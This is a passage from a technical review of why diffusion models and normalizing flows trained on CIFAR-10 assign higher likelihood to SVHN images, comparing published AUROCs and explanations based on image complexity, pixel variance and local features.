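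Flow matching weights the noise levels differently from the simple diffusion loss, so the inversion does not depend on one particular choice of training weights. *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021) describes flows that also follow a differential equation between images and noise but learn by maximizing the likelihood directly. Its histogram again shows higher log-likelihood per dimension for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, which suggests that the inversion does not depend on denoising at all.

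### Evidence without a plain AUROC

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, plotted negative log-likelihoods for a score-based diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels. SVHN images had lower values, and so higher likelihood, than CIFAR-10 images. The researchers give no AUROC for this comparison. They used it to motivate applying diffusion models to a classifier's features, where CIFAR-10 images correctly had the higher likelihood.

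*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) contains a similar histogram for a model that also receives a label. It shows the joint likelihood of each image and the label a classifier predicts for it. SVHN images generally scored higher than CIFAR-10 images, but not after the labels were perturbed. Restricting the CIFAR-10 images to selected subsets then shifted their histogram further up. The result with unperturbed labels agrees with the other measurements, but a score that changes so much with the label is weak evidence about the likelihood of the image alone.

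Some published SVHN results for diffusion models don't show whether SVHN or CIFAR-10 images get higher likelihood. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports large gains in outlier detection from a variational bound, but its score is the absolute distance between an image's negative log-likelihood and the model's entropy. This distance is large for images with either unusually high or unusually low likelihood, so the detector can succeed on SVHN whichever dataset has the higher likelihood.

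### The result that disagrees

Goodier and Campbell wanted to correct the likelihood for image complexity, and their main score is a difference between two losses. As a baseline they also tested the whole training objective, averaged over all noise levels:

L(x) = (1/T) Σ w(t) ‖ε − ε̂‖₁, with w(t) = 0.5 + t/T

The symbol ‖·‖₁ stands for the sum of absolute errors. The diffusion model had T = 1,000 time steps and a cosine noise schedule, and was trained for 100 epochs with the same kind of absolute error as its loss. They drew 1,000 images at random from each test set and evaluated each at 100 evenly spaced noise levels. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.941, which they called "surprisingly good".

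The paper's own loss curves suggest the opposite, that the average of L is higher for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN. For the model trained on CIFAR-10, the average loss was higher on CIFAR-10 images than on SVHN images at every time step, so any weighted average over time steps with positive weights is also higher. The paper concluded from these curves that CIFAR-10 images had the lower likelihood.

The AUROC measures how often the CIFAR-10 image in a CIFAR-10/SVHN pair has the lower loss, while the curve shows average losses, so the two can disagree in principle. An AUROC of 0.941 in the correct direction means that the CIFAR-10 image has the lower loss in 94.1% of pairs. For CIFAR-10 to still have the higher average loss, the differences in the other 5.9% of pairs would have to be, on average, about 16 times as large as those in the rest. That would require a few CIFAR-10 images to have very high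 losses, and nothing in the paper suggests that they do.

Goodier and Campbell's score uses absolute errors, whereas the variational bound adds up squared errors. Suppose the network's error is 0.5 at every pixel of one image, but 0.1 at half the pixels of a second image and 0.8 at the rest. The second image has the lower mean absolute error (0.45 compared with 0.5) but the higher mean squared error (0.325 compared with 0.25). Absolute errors can therefore favour images that combine a plain background with a detailed subject, as many CIFAR-10 photographs do. A network trained on absolute errors also learns the median of the possible noise values instead of their mean, so its output no longer gives the score function exactly. These differences could make the AUROC differ from that of a true bound. They do not explain why it disagrees with the loss curves, because Goodier and Campbell used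 absolute errors in both training and evaluation.

The weighting factor w(t) rises from 0.5 for clean images to 1.5 for pure noise, which shifts some emphasis from fine detail to coarse layout. Averaging evenly over time steps has a much larger effect, because with a cosine schedule it reduces the weight of the lightest noise levels several hundredfold. The combined weights are far from those of the bound, and a score dominated by coarse layout could well rank images differently. Goodier and Campbell defend their choice with Kingma and Gao's result about bounds on noisy copies of the data, but that result requires a weight that never falls as noise increases, and the combined weight falls at heavy noise. The weights are also all positive, so if CIFAR-10 has a higher loss than SVHN at every time step, they cannot make its average loss lower.

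With 1,000 images from each set, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.94 is less than 0.01. Scoring each image at only 100 noise levels adds random error, which moves the AUROC towards 0.5 but would not normally move it past 0.5.

A reversed sign would resolve the contradiction. Goodier and Campbell defined their main score as the loss at light noise minus the whole loss, so that higher values indicate in-distribution images, but higher values of a plain loss indicate outliers. If they passed the whole loss to the same evaluation code without changing its sign, the code would have counted a pair as correct whenever the CIFAR-10 image had the higher loss. The AUROC in the usual direction would then be 1 − 0.941 = 0.059, which agrees with the loss curves and is close to the 0.064 and 0.091 that other groups found.

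Their greyscale result offers some support. They report 0.784 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. Reversing the sign of their score would change this to 0.216, close to the 0.240 that Kamkari and colleagues measured on the same pair with the probability-flow likelihood. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the two scores weight noise levels very differently. The loss curves for this pair also cross, so 0.784 could be correct as it stands.

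A reversed sign is still an inference from the published numbers. Goodier and Campbell's main text explains the direction of the corrected score but not the direction in which they used the whole objective. Kamkari and colleagues could not reproduce that paper's results for the corrected score. They offer a different explanation, which is that they had adapted the method from the variational formulation to a score-based model. That change alone cannot explain the 0.941 for the whole objective, because Heng and colleagues also used the variational formulation and found 0.091. Rerunning the original evaluation with the sign stated would settle whether it was reversed. Even if 0.941 is right, it applies to a weighted absolute error and would not show that the likelihood ranks the two datasets correctly.

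### All measurements on this pair

The five undisputed values for diffusion and flow-matching models cover much the same range as the values for older deep models. In the table, "inverted" means that the source gives no AUROC, but its histogram shows higher likelihoods for SVHN than for CIFAR-10.

| Source | Model trained on CIFAR-10 | Score | Images compared | AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
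| Kamkari and colleagues | Neural spline flow, for comparison | Exact flow likelihood | 32,768 draws from each test set | 0.063 |
| Kamkari and colleagues | Variance-preserving diffusion | Probability flow, 25 Euler steps, 25 trace draws | 32,768 draws from each test set | 0.064 |
| Kamkari and colleagues | Variance-exploding diffusion | Probability flow | 32,768 draws from each test set | 0.088 |
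| Heng and colleagues | Improved DDPM checkpoint | Variational bound, 1,000 evaluations | Training sets in the histogram, possibly test sets | 0.091 |
| Bomatter and colleagues | Flow matching | Likelihood from the flow equation, adaptive solver | Full test sets | 0.105 |
| Liu and colleagues | Checkpoint released by Song and colleagues | Probability flow, Song and colleagues' code | Full test sets | 0.180 |
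| Ding and colleagues | Score-based diffusion | Negative log-likelihood | Histogram | Inverted |
| *Towards a Certificate of Trust* | Diffusion with labels | Joint likelihood of image and predicted label | Histogram of test images | Inverted, until the labels are perturbed |
| *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* | Continuous flow, for comparison | Log-likelihood per dimension | Histogram | Inverted |
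| Goodier and Campbell | Diffusion trained on absolute error | Weighted absolute error, 100 noise levels | 1,000 from each test set | 0.941 as reported; 0.059 if the sign is reversed |

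## Other outlier sets, reversed pairs and the model's own samples

SVHN is close to the worst outlier set for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The same model separates most other outlier sets from CIFAR-10 about as well as chance, and a model trained on SVHN almost always ranks the other colour datasets correctly. The CIFAR-10 model assigns its lowest likelihoods to images it generated itself.

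### Other outliers for CIFAR-10 models

CIFAR-100 contains photographs of the same size and style as those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 different classes. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and Textures contains photographs of patterned surfaces. The table gives AUROCs for diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Outlier set | Kamkari and colleagues, probability flow | Heng and colleagues, variational bound | Liu and colleagues, probability flow |
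|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.528 | 0.521 | 0.520 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.452 | – | – |
| Textures | – | 0.609 | – |
| CelebA | 0.360 | 0.574 | – |

The three CIFAR-100 values agree to within 0.008. With 10,000 test images in each set, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.004, so CIFAR-10 images have a real but tiny advantage in likelihood. Replacing the classes while keeping the style of photograph hardly changes the likelihood, which fits the earlier estimate of how little an image's class contributes to it. The flow that Kamkari and colleagues trained does equally well, with an AUROC of 0.521.

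The two groups that tested CelebA disagree about whether the ranking is inverted. Results for older models also vary, with Wang and colleagues reporting AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.88 on this pair. One likely reason is that CelebA has no standard 32 by 32 version, so each group has to crop and shrink the much larger original portraits. Kamkari and colleagues used a simplified, cropped version. A tight crop fills the frame with smooth skin, while a loose one keeps hair and background and fits more detail into each pixel.

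The method of shrinking also matters, because averaging neighbouring pixels gives a smoother image than skipping pixels. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) found that blurred CIFAR-10 images had higher likelihood than the originals under a diffusion model, so smoothing probably raises the likelihood. A tighter crop or a smoother resize would therefore give the portraits higher likelihood and lower the AUROC.

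Heng and colleagues showed how large such effects can be, although they used their own detector, which measures the path from image to noise rather than likelihood. Their model took 64 by 64 images, so they enlarged CIFAR-10 images, which blurs them, and shrank CelebA portraits, which does not. The detector then separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.999. When they first shrank the portraits to 32 by 32 and then enlarged both sets the same way, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

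Differences in image preparation may not explain the whole gap of 0.214 between the two CelebA results. When Kamkari and colleagues switched from a variance-preserving to a variance-exploding noise process, their CelebA AUROC rose from 0.360 to 0.485 on the same portraits, while their SVHN value hardly changed. A single AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA is therefore weak evidence about diffusion models in general.

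### Models trained on other photographs

Diffusion models trained on other photographs also give SVHN images too high a likelihood. Kamkari and colleagues measured AUROCs against SVHN of 0.045 for a model trained on CIFAR-100, 0.087 for CelebA and 0.219 for Tiny ImageNet. The corresponding flows scored 0.072, 0.146 and 0.154, so the diffusion model did worse than the flow on CIFAR-100 and CelebA but better on Tiny ImageNet. Heng and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.105 for a diffusion model trained on CelebA, and Liu and colleagues found 0.193 for one trained on CIFAR-100.

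These models do much better when the outliers are other photographs. The CelebA model scored between 0.844 and 0.877 against CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the Tiny ImageNet model scored between 0.880 and 0.895 against CelebA and the two CIFAR sets.

The Tiny ImageNet diffusion model's AUROC of 0.882 against CIFAR-10 reverses an earlier result, in which Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow, trained on ImageNet, gave CIFAR-10 modestly higher likelihood than ImageNet. The reversal probably has nothing to do with diffusion, because the flow trained on Tiny ImageNet also shows it, with an AUROC of 0.805. Tiny ImageNet images are 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking them to 32 by 32 may have smoothed them. That would also explain why the CIFAR-10 model gives them slightly higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

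### Models trained on SVHN

When the training set is SVHN, likelihood detects outliers almost perfectly. With CIFAR-10 as the outlier set, Liu and colleagues measured 0.974, Heng and colleagues 0.990, and Kamkari and colleagues 0.996. SVHN models score at least 0.970 on every outlier set in the three studies.

This success is weaker evidence of familiarity than it looks, because likelihood might rank images by some fixed property, such as smoothness, whatever the training data. Models trained on datasets A and B would then put every pair of images in the same order. If the A image had the higher likelihood in 10% of pairs with one image from each dataset, the B image would have it in the other 90%, and the two models' AUROCs would add up to 1. If each model reliably gave higher likelihood to images from its own dataset, the AUROCs would add up to 2. The table applies this test to AUROCs from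 Kamkari and colleagues.

| Datasets A and B | Diffusion model trained on A | Diffusion model trained on B | Sum, diffusion | Sum, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.528 | 0.470 | 0.998 | 1.011 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.064 | 0.996 | 1.060 | 1.050 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.087 | 0.996 | 1.083 | 1.142 |
| Tiny ImageNet and SVHN | 0.219 | 0.996 | 1.215 | 1.143 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.360 | 0.877 | 1.237 | 1.312 |
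| CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 0.452 | 0.882 | 1.334 | 1.290 |
| CelebA and Tiny ImageNet | 0.844 | 0.895 | 1.739 | 1.727 |

For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the sum is barely above 1. A fixed score that ignored the training data could match the 0.064 and get 0.936 in the other direction. The sum is close to 2 only for CelebA and Tiny ImageNet, where likelihood distinguishes the unfamiliar images whichever set the model was trained on. Diffusion models have the higher sum in four rows and flows in three, but most of the differences are small.

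Training can have an effect even when the sum is near 1. If a fixed property separates two datasets almost completely, training can greatly raise the likelihood a model gives its own data without changing the order of many image pairs. In the earlier Glow results, for example, training on SVHN instead of CIFAR-10 lowered the bits per dimension on SVHN test images by 0.332. This is a large improvement, but less than a third of the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under the CIFAR-10 model.

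### The mismatch within SVHN

SVHN's official test set is also easier than its training set. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, compared random subsets of 10,000 images using the Fréchet Inception distance, here a measure of how far apart two sets of real images are. Two subsets of the training set were 3.3 apart, while a training subset and a test subset were 16.7 apart. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2.

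Xiao and colleagues trained a variational diffusion model, the kind that Kingma and colleagues introduced, on SVHN. It gave the test images much higher likelihood than its own training images. After Xiao and colleagues pooled the two sets, shuffled them and split them again, the training images had slightly higher likelihood, as is usual. The mismatch between the original sets hardly affected a digit classifier, so they suspect that the original test set contains the same kinds of images as the training set but a larger share of easy ones.

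For a model trained on SVHN, easy test images raise the in-distribution likelihoods and therefore the AUROC. This may partly explain the values of 0.970 and above, which nobody has recomputed on the new split. The mismatch between the SVHN training and test sets can also affect results for a model trained on CIFAR-10. If that model also gives the easy images higher likelihood, the inversion will look somewhat stronger on the SVHN test set than on the SVHN training set. The mismatch cannot be the cause of the inversion, because the histogram that Heng and colleagues plotted from SVHN training images is also inverted.

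### Where diffusion models and flows disagree

The clearest differences between the two types of model come from greyscale images. EMNIST extends MNIST with handwritten letters, and Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets. Kamkari and colleagues measured these AUROCs:

| Trained on | Outliers | Flow | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.240 |
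| FashionMNIST | EMNIST | 0.394 | 0.339 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.952 |
| EMNIST | MNIST | 0.540 | 0.830 |
| EMNIST | Omniglot | 0.389 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | EMNIST | 0.987 | 0.846 |

When trained on FashionMNIST clothing images, the flow almost always gives Omniglot characters higher likelihood than clothes, whereas the diffusion model nearly always does the opposite. The EMNIST models differ in the same way. With MNIST digits as the outliers, the FashionMNIST diffusion model errs less often than the flow but still usually gives the digits higher likelihood than clothes. Liu and colleagues confirm this inversion with an AUROC of 0.172. They also found an inversion, with an AUROC of 0.152, for a diffusion model trained on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and tested on MNIST.

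The Omniglot results show that a diffusion model does not always make the same errors as a flow, but they don't show why, because the two models used different versions of the images. The flow used 28 by 28 pixel images and a logit transform, which stretches the scale near black and near white, where most of the pixels in a line drawing lie. The diffusion model used images resized to 32 by 32, without that transform. Resizing changes the edges of thin strokes, and an Omniglot image contains little besides strokes.

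The solver may also affect the result. Extra solver steps worsened the ranking of FashionMNIST against MNIST, so 0.240 is probably too favourable, but Kamkari and colleagues did not repeat that check on Omniglot. A variance-exploding model scored 0.953 on FashionMNIST against Omniglot, so the result at least doesn't depend on the noise process. Training both types of model on identical images and using more solver steps would show how much of the difference comes from diffusion itself.

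### Averages of two photographs

Another difference appears when the outliers are blends of CIFAR-10 images. Two images x_0 and x_1 can be mixed pixel by pixel:

x_α = αx_1 + (1 − α)x_0

At α = ½, the blend of two images looks like a double exposure. CIFAR-10 contains few if any such images, so a model should ideally give the blend lower likelihood than the two originals.

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) tested a version of Glow that also uses class labels on blends of 1,179 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes. On average, the blends had slightly higher likelihood than the original images. Every blend passed a likelihood threshold that only 78.6% of real CIFAR-10 test images pass. On MNIST, the blends had lower likelihood than the originals, as one would hope.

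Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 with class labels. They computed the probability-flow likelihood at 24 values of α for each of 500 pairs, and on average it fell between the likelihoods of the two endpoints. The choice of pairs is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Fetaya and colleagues kept only endpoints that passed their threshold, which raised the endpoints' likelihood and made it harder for the blends to exceed it.

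A Gaussian model shows why likelihood might rise. Averaging two independent images partly cancels their deviations from the mean. Measured in the model's own standard deviations, the expected squared distance from the mean is D for a typical image with D pixel values, but only D/2 for the midpoint of two such images. The log-density at a point is a constant minus half its squared distance, so the midpoint gains

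½(D − D/2) = D/4 nats,

or 0.36 bits per dimension. More generally, likelihood cannot dip below both endpoints under any log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm never curves upwards along a straight line. The diffusion model's density must therefore have valleys between photographs that a Gaussian cannot have, and that the flow did not show on average.

These valleys don't help with SVHN. A blend of two images has overlapping, half-transparent outlines that are rare in photographs, while a house number has ordinary edges and plain surfaces. A model can give blends low likelihood and still give SVHN high likelihood. Zimmermann and colleagues plotted only the average likelihood and its spread, without an AUROC, so we don't know how reliably likelihood could detect a single blend.

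### Images generated by the model

Kamkari and colleagues also replaced the in-distribution test images with images the model had generated. If the model's density matched the data's, this would make no difference, because generated images and test images would have the same distribution of likelihoods.

| Trained on | Outliers | Diffusion, test images | Diffusion, samples | Flow, test images | Flow, samples |
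|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.360 | 0.000 | 0.391 | 0.239 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.452 | 0.065 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.528 | 0.120 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.146 | 0.148 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.774 | 0.987 | 0.970 |

A value of 0.000 means that a generated CIFAR-10 image has higher likelihood than an SVHN image in fewer than one draw in 2,000. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 test images have nearly the same likelihoods, so the CIFAR-100 row roughly compares samples with real CIFAR-10 images. By this comparison, a diffusion sample has higher likelihood than a real test image only about one time in eight. The SVHN model almost never gives a CIFAR-10 image a higher likelihood than a real SVHN image, but it gives a CIFAR-10 image a higher likelihood than one of its own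 samples 23% of the time.

The flow's samples are much closer to its test images in likelihood, although the diffusion samples look far better. One possible cause is noise in the diffusion samples that is too faint to notice. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually so similar that the differences between them vary little. If a sample has extra noise as large as the normal variation in one of these differences, a Gaussian model would lower its log-likelihood by ½ nat, or 0.72 bits, and an image has many such differences. Kamkari and colleagues offer an explanation for flows, based on how their layers encode sharp edges, but leave the question open for diffusion models.

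Another possible explanation is that the random process that generates the samples has a different density from the deterministic probability-flow equation used to compute their likelihood. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) introduces a way to estimate the random process's log-density while it generates an image. For 512 images from each of two CIFAR-10 diffusion models, the correlations between this estimate and the probability-flow likelihood were 0.996 and 0.999, so the two densities probably rank samples in nearly the same order. However, a correlation would not reveal a constant offset that lowered the probability-flow likelihood of every sample.

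The results for colour images are more reliable than those for greyscale ones. In the full results from Kamkari and colleagues, diffusion samples score 0.000 on every greyscale pair, including MNIST samples against FashionMNIST. A smaller comparison in the same paper, with 512 images per set, gives 0.843 for that pair. Sampling error with 512 images is below 0.02, so at least one value must be wrong or come from a different set-up. For CIFAR-10 samples against SVHN, both comparisons give 0.000.

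Other images besides SVHN also have higher likelihood than a diffusion model's samples. Karczewski and colleagues searched for them by taking partly noised images and following the reverse process without its random term. This produced blank images when the starting noise was heavy, cartoon-like drawings when it was moderate, and blurry pictures when it was light. These images had far higher likelihood than ordinary samples, although the training data contained no cartoons and ordinary sampling never produced such images.

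## Image complexity and pixel statistics as the cause

Smooth, low-contrast images have high likelihood under most models of raw pixels, whatever the training set. SVHN images are usually simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs, and a measure of simplicity alone ranks SVHN above CIFAR-10, as flows do. There is less evidence that simplicity explains the likelihoods given by diffusion models. Blurring an image raises its likelihood under a diffusion model, and the denoising error is lower on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 at every noise level. But nobody appears to have published a correlation between image complexity and the likelihoods that a CIFAR-10 diffusion model gives to SVHN images.

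### Compressed size

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà et al., 2019) compared the likelihoods that Glow and PixelCNN++ models trained on CIFAR-10 gave to 12 sets of images, all converted to 32 by 32 colour. Under PixelCNN++, images of a single random colour had the highest average likelihood, followed by Omniglot, MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN. CIFAR-10 came sixth, ahead of CIFAR-100, two sets of portraits, Tiny ImageNet and traffic signs, and random noise came last.

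Likelihood seems to fall as images become more complex. An ideal measure of an image's complexity would be the length of the shortest program that outputs it, but no algorithm can compute that length in general. Serrà and colleagues instead used the size of the losslessly compressed image, which is an upper bound on that length. The correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compressor, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST.

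These correlations pool all the datasets, and the extreme datasets inflate them. If each dataset counts equally, random noise alone contributes three quarters of the variance in the datasets' average log-likelihoods under PixelCNN++. Any score that put noise at one end and flat colours at the other would correlate strongly with likelihood here, even if it failed to rank ordinary photographs by likelihood.

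Comparing CIFAR-10 with one outlier set at a time is more informative. The first column of numbers in this table gives the AUROC of a score that uses no trained model and treats images with larger PNG files as more likely to be outliers.

| Outlier set | PNG size alone | Glow likelihood | PixelCNN++ likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Traffic signs | 0.356 | 0.609 | 0.599 |
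| CelebA | 0.414 | 0.621 | 0.624 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.483 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.548 | 0.663 | 0.642 |

Scoring images by PNG file size, with smaller files ranked higher, reproduces the SVHN inversion almost exactly. PNG compression isn't trained on any data, so a score can rank SVHN above CIFAR-10 without learning anything from CIFAR-10.

File size predicts likelihood less well for the other datasets. CelebA portraits and traffic signs usually compress to smaller files than CIFAR-10 images, yet they have lower likelihood. For Glow, part of this difference arises because Serrà and colleagues compared the other datasets with CIFAR-10's training images, and even CIFAR-10's test images had an AUROC of 0.564 when treated as outliers. For PixelCNN++ that figure was only 0.506, so most of the difference must come from something the model learned from CIFAR-10, or from PNG being a crude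 compressor.

Serrà and colleagues also made progressively simpler images by averaging random noise over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, then 4 by 4 and so on up to 32 by 32, and enlarging each result to full size. The likelihood under Glow rose as the blocks grew. However, the averaging reduces contrast as well as detail, because the mean of a k by k block of independent values has 1/k² of their variance.

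### Contrast and pixel variance

Nalisnick and colleagues had already proposed an explanation based on contrast. They approximated the log-density near a point x₀ by a second-order expansion:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + ∇log p(x₀)ᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀH(x − x₀)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀. If SVHN and CIFAR-10 both have mean x₀, the linear term averages to zero, and SVHN's average lead over CIFAR-10 is

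½ Tr[H(Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)]

where each Σ is a covariance matrix. The assumption of equal means is rough, since the two means differ by up to 38 of the 256 intensity levels at some pixels.

For the version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, Nalisnick and colleagues reduced their expression for the difference in likelihood between the two datasets to a sum over the three colour channels. Each term is the difference in pixel variance, SVHN minus CIFAR-10, times a negative number. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the variances summed over all 1,024 pixel positions are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. SVHN has the smaller variance in every channel, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the network learns. Nalisnick and colleagues describe this as SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. In support, they found that moving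 all pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets.

The earlier one-dimensional example, in which a correct Gaussian density gave low-variance outliers higher likelihood than the data, extends to whole images and shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the model describes an image by d independent coefficients and has the correct mean and variance of each one for the training data. Apart from a constant, the log-density is minus half the sum of the squared coefficients, with each coefficient measured from its mean in units of its own standard deviation. This sum averages d for in-distribution images. If outliers have the same means but only a fraction r of the variance in every coefficient, the sum averages rd, and their average log-likelihood is higher by

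(d/2)(1 − r) nats

With d = 3,072 and r = 0.5, the lead is 768 nats, or 0.36 bits per dimension.

The actual pixel variances predict a much smaller lead for SVHN. Its total variance is 82% of CIFAR-10's, which would put it ahead by about 0.13 bits per dimension in a Gaussian model with independent pixels, roughly an eighth of its lead of 1.075 bits per dimension under Glow. Pixel variance explains the single-colour images even less well. Their colours are uniformly random, so each pixel value has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, compared with about 0.06 for CIFAR-10. Pixel variance alone would give them lower likelihood than CIFAR-10, but they had the highest average likelihood of all 12 sets.

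Single-colour images have no variation between neighbouring pixels. The coefficients in the Gaussian example can represent this variation if they describe principal components instead of single pixels. Principal components are uncorrelated patterns spread over the whole image. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the components that describe fine detail have small variances. Halving the contrast of a faint texture therefore raises the likelihood as much as halving a large difference in brightness.

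Fine detail also accounts for most of the coefficients. In a CIFAR-10 image, 768 numbers record the average colour of every 2 by 2 block, and the other 2,304 describe differences within the blocks. SVHN images could therefore have nearly the same overall contrast as CIFAR-10 images and still get much higher likelihoods because they lack fine detail. Wang and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10, including the covariances between pixels, and its AUROC against SVHN was 0.02.

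Even this model cannot reproduce the full gap under Glow. The largest gap a Gaussian can produce is half a nat per coefficient, or 0.72 bits per dimension, which occurs at r = 0, when every outlier is identical to the mean image. Deep models can exceed this limit because their uncertainty about one pixel can depend on the values of the surrounding pixels. In a smooth region, the model can predict a pixel within a narrow range, and each halving of that range raises the pixel's log-likelihood by one bit. A gap of 1.075 bits per dimension would arise if the typical range were about 2.1 times narrower on SVHN than on CIFAR-10.

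The Gaussian example also separates the two datasets too cleanly. With 3,072 independent coefficients, the log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 39 nats across in-distribution images, so a difference of 768 nats would leave no overlap. Real photographs vary much more in smoothness. An airplane against a clear sky can be simpler than a house number on a brick wall, which helps explain why measured AUROCs are around 0.1 instead of 0.

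A model can favor low-contrast images without giving SVHN higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models*, trained a model that generates images by roughly reversing the steps of a convolutional classifier. Among the images with the highest and lowest likelihood, those with dull backgrounds tended to score higher than those with strong contrast. Yet SVHN's average log-likelihood was −59.6, slightly below CIFAR-10's −55.6, and the two histograms largely overlapped.

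### Local features in flows

Two studies from 2020 examined what flows learn that gives low-contrast, easily compressed images high likelihood. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels, along with a way of turning images into noise that is general rather than specific to the training set.

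Coupling layers encourage this because each one copies half of its input and uses that half to predict how to transform the rest. When the copied half includes a pixel's immediate neighbours, a good prediction requires little more than interpolation, which works as well on house numbers as on CIFAR-10 images. Layers also co-adapt, according to the summary in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022), so later layers can use information that earlier ones have passed on about the pixels they must predict. One remedy is a bottleneck, which compresses the prediction network's input into fewer dimensions and so loses the exact values of neighbouring pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues report that such changes to the coupling layers improve outlier detection.

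Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions and Features*, tested how much of Glow's likelihood comes from local features. They measured the difference between each pixel and the mean of the 3 by 3 block around it, and built a histogram of these differences. SVHN had the sharpest peak at zero, so its pixels are closest in value to their neighbours. They then scored each image by adding up the log-probabilities of its differences. This crude score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood on CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. For small Glow models trained on 8 by 8 patches, the correlations were above 0.95.

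In another experiment, Schirrmeister and colleagues separated local texture from image content using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitudes give the strength of each wave, and the phases determine where the waves line up to form edges and shapes. The researchers combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The resulting images looked more like the ones that supplied the phases, but their likelihoods had a correlation above 0.8 with those of the amplitude images and below 0.05 with those of the phase images.

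A Gaussian model would behave in much the same way. If the covariance between two pixels depends only on their relative position, and the image wraps around at its edges, then apart from the effect of the mean, the log-density is a weighted sum of squared Fourier amplitudes and doesn't depend on the phases. Glow can represent far more than a Gaussian can, but its likelihood in this test depended mostly on the same statistics.

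The training set had little effect on how Glow models ranked images by likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, the large collection that contains the CIFAR images. The rank correlation between the likelihoods of every pair of models was above 0.96. This fits the earlier finding that the AUROCs of a CIFAR-10 flow and an SVHN flow add up to 1.05, close to the 1 expected if both models ranked images identically.

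Glow processes images at three successively coarser scales, each of which contributes a term to the log-likelihood. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the first two terms had AUROCs of 0.070 and 0.135, while the coarsest had 0.929. The coarsest term therefore contained information that could distinguish the datasets, but the finer terms varied over a much larger range and dominated the full likelihood, which had an AUROC of 0.088.

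### What carries over to diffusion models

The explanation based on coupling layers does not apply directly to diffusion models. A diffusion network receives every pixel of the noisy image at once and does not predict one half of the image from a copy of the other half. The inversion also occurs in PixelCNN++ and the multivariate Gaussian, which have no coupling layers.

Convolution is a more plausible shared cause, because the U-Nets in most diffusion models are also built from convolutions, each of which combines nearby pixels. Schirrmeister and colleagues tested this with a Glow that used fully connected layers, in which every input can affect every output directly. When trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, it had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.15 for the convolutional version. But it fitted FashionMNIST far worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension compared with 2.9, so it may have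 failed to learn the local structure that makes digits easy to encode. The comparison also covers only greyscale images. The multivariate Gaussian has no convolutions, yet it almost always gives SVHN images higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

The argument from fine detail does not depend on architecture, so it applies to diffusion models too. A model that fits pixel densities well has to assign higher likelihood to predictable pixels, because they take fewer bits to encode. This does not establish how large the effect is in a trained network, and nobody appears to have repeated the patch or Fourier experiments on a diffusion model. The closest evidence comes from measurements by Kamkari and colleagues, in which the AUROCs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN sum to 1.060 for diffusion models.

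### Denoising error at each noise level

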